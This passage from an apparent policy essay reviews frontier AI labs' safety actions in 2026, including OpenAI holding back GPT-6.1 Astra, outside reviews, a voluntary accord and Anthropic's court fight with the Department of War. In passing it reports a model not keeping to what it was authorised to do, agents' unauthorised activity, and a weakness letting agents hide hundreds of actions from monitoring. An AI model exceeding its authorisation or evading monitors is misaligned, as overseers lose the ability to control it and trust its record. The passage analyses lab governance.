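Neither company needed permission to pause, and both decided for themselves to resume, unlike the influenza researchers, who waited for governments to write rules. The companies paused because they could not reliably contain their existing models, which was embarrassing and could have exposed them to lawsuits. Pausing because a lab thought its next model would be too powerful would be harder, and these cases don't show that a lab would do it.

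### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began giving selected customers access to GPT-6 Astra in September. It then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the successor had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back until it could meet its safety standards, and set no release date. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of what people might do with it, but its concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was what the model itself might do, which it could not have learned much about by watching how the public used a smaller version.

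The decision probably cost OpenAI much more than delaying GPT-2 did, because the company had almost no products in 2019 and now depends on selling access to its best models. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, though, which made waiting easier. A lab whose current model had fallen behind its rivals' would find it harder to hold back the next one.

### Letting outsiders in

After the July break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, review its internal systems. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

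The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could go further, because they would stay long enough to check. A lab can let them in without any rival's consent, but it can presumably also send them away unless it signs a contract that forbids this. The arrangement is too new to show whether the evaluators would publish something the company wanted to keep quiet.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), is voluntary and has no legal force. All the signatories except xAI had already signed the White House commitments of 2023.

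The accord improves on those commitments by including an auditor. But an auditor who only confirmed that a lab had internal controls, much as Responsible Care's auditors did with chemical companies, could easily have missed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War that year. Disagreements over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models began that autumn. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic asked for two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

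Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons by themselves, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It added that, as far as it knew, its exceptions for these two uses had never affected a government mission. The department objected on principle to a private supplier deciding how the military used a product it had bought.

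Days before the talks collapsed, Hegseth proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. On 27 February 2026, Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) called it the first such designation of an American company.

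Anthropic chose to fight the designation, but its chief executive, Amodei, promised in early March to keep supplying the military with its models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also stressed that the designation applied only to work on the department's own contracts, so most customers could carry on as before. He apologised for the tone of an angry internal post that had leaked.

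According to Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter backing Anthropic's limits and asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The letter resembled the protest over Project Maven but had less effect. The department soon found another supplier, as customers had in earlier cases where one company refused. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department on 28 February, and Altman said it included similar limits on surveillance and weapons, though critics doubted that its wording would restrain the military much.

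Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected public statements about the dispute and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. She also thought that the threat to compel Anthropic's help made little sense if officials believed it was a saboteur, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.

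An appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September in the case about the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), two of the three judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would add restrictions on work the military considered necessary. On this reasoning, any lab that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could be a supply chain risk, whatever its motives.

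The department could therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but the odds also depend on how many similar requests it has refused.

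Anthropic held to both limits. It lost its military business and perhaps some sales to defence contractors, but it may have gained elsewhere. Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, and that Anthropic's valuation reached $800 billion in April. Apple's refusal to help the FBI may also have been good for business. Anthropic's position would have been much riskier for a lab with few other customers.

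### The record beside the 2023 list

These actions can be compared with the list of affordances for labs that AI Impacts published in January 2023. The comparison is the author's own, and some of the matches are debatable.

| Action on the list | What labs have done |
|---|---|
| Deploy a system, or choose not to | Often done. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic withheld Mythos. |
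| Improve operational security | Done, mostly after incidents |
| Open up to an outside auditor | Begun in 2026 |
| Open up to other labs | Tried in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results |
| Merge with another lab | Proposed in November 2023, when OpenAI's board approached Anthropic, which declined |
| Commit to stop and assist | Promised by OpenAI in 2018 but never carried out |
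| Coordinate with other labs to avoid risky systems | Discussed, but no lab has announced a binding agreement |

Labs have mostly taken actions that one company can take alone. They have made much less progress on actions that need a rival's agreement, which are also the ones that could slow a race. The most encouraging exception came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic trusted each other with access to their models for testing. Each then published criticisms of the other's models.

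Some entries are too broad to check. AI Impacts lists "Acquire resources", which every lab has done on an enormous scale. It also lists taking part in "pivotal acts", which are actions that decisively change how the arrival of powerful AI turns out, and nobody could say with confidence whether a lab has done that yet.

The list also omits several things that labs went on to do. It includes influencing politics, but not refusing a customer's terms or suing a government. It also omits writing a rule in advance for when to stop, which Anthropic did eight months later. The entry "Pursue AI capabilities" covers choosing not to pursue them, but it lacks the details an executive would need to copy a lab that interrupts its training and restarts it under new conditions. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the list includes nothing like that,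 perhaps because few people in 2023 expected labs to need it.

Withdrawing a promise is also missing. Google and Anthropic have both openly withdrawn promises, and OpenAI left its promise to stop and assist out of its new principles. Anyone drafting a pledge for a lab should plan for its leaders wanting to drop it later, for instance by requiring a public explanation and several months' notice.

### Did earlier precedents influence the labs?

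None of this shows that studying the past changed what a lab did. Labs could have thought of these actions without any influence from AI Impacts' list. There is only a little evidence that people at labs thought about precedents when making decisions.

The clearest example from a private document is about racing, and comes from an email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and asked whether to start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman made the comparison privately while he was still deciding what to do, so he probably wasn't using it only to justify a decision, though he may have meant little more than a large and urgent project.

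Two of the safety measures drew openly on other fields. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it pointed to long-running debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity about publishing dangerous research, and hoped that its decision would become a case study. Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its 2023 scaling policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to handle dangerous germs. The biosafety levels were influenced by the graded containment that biologists agreed on at Asilomar. Anthropic's policy is therefore the best example of a lab borrowing the structure of an earlier arrangement as well as its name. Labs have also cited precedents when proposing outside supervision. Amodei mentioned bank supervisors and Altman mentioned the IAEA, but they may have used these only to explain ideas they already had.

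Holden Karnofsky is the most direct link between this research and a lab. He commissioned the case studies of standards in other industries, then joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its scaling policy. He therefore knew of dozens of precedents, but it is not publicly known whether any of them affected the text. Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise after two and a half years, which did not fit the lesson he had drawn from farm animal welfare about how long a standard's first version lasts.

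The companies mostly didn't cite precedents when explaining what they did in 2026. OpenAI's August account of its pause mentions no earlier moratorium in any field. Anthropic's statements on the military dispute don't mention Apple or Project Maven, though the company warned that the designation would itself set "a dangerous precedent". The people involved may well have discussed all of these cases privately. Minutes and emails would show whether they did, but such records usually become public only through lawsuits or archives, years later.

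Labs have more visibly followed one another. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* three months after Anthropic's scaling policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework the following May. Altman matched the promise of embedded evaluators within a day. This fits Katja Grace's guess that people mostly notice the actions they have seen others take, although labs also copy rivals to avoid looking careless. Someone who wants several labs to adopt an unfamiliar measure might therefore do best to persuade one of them with historical cases and let the others see that lab adopt it.
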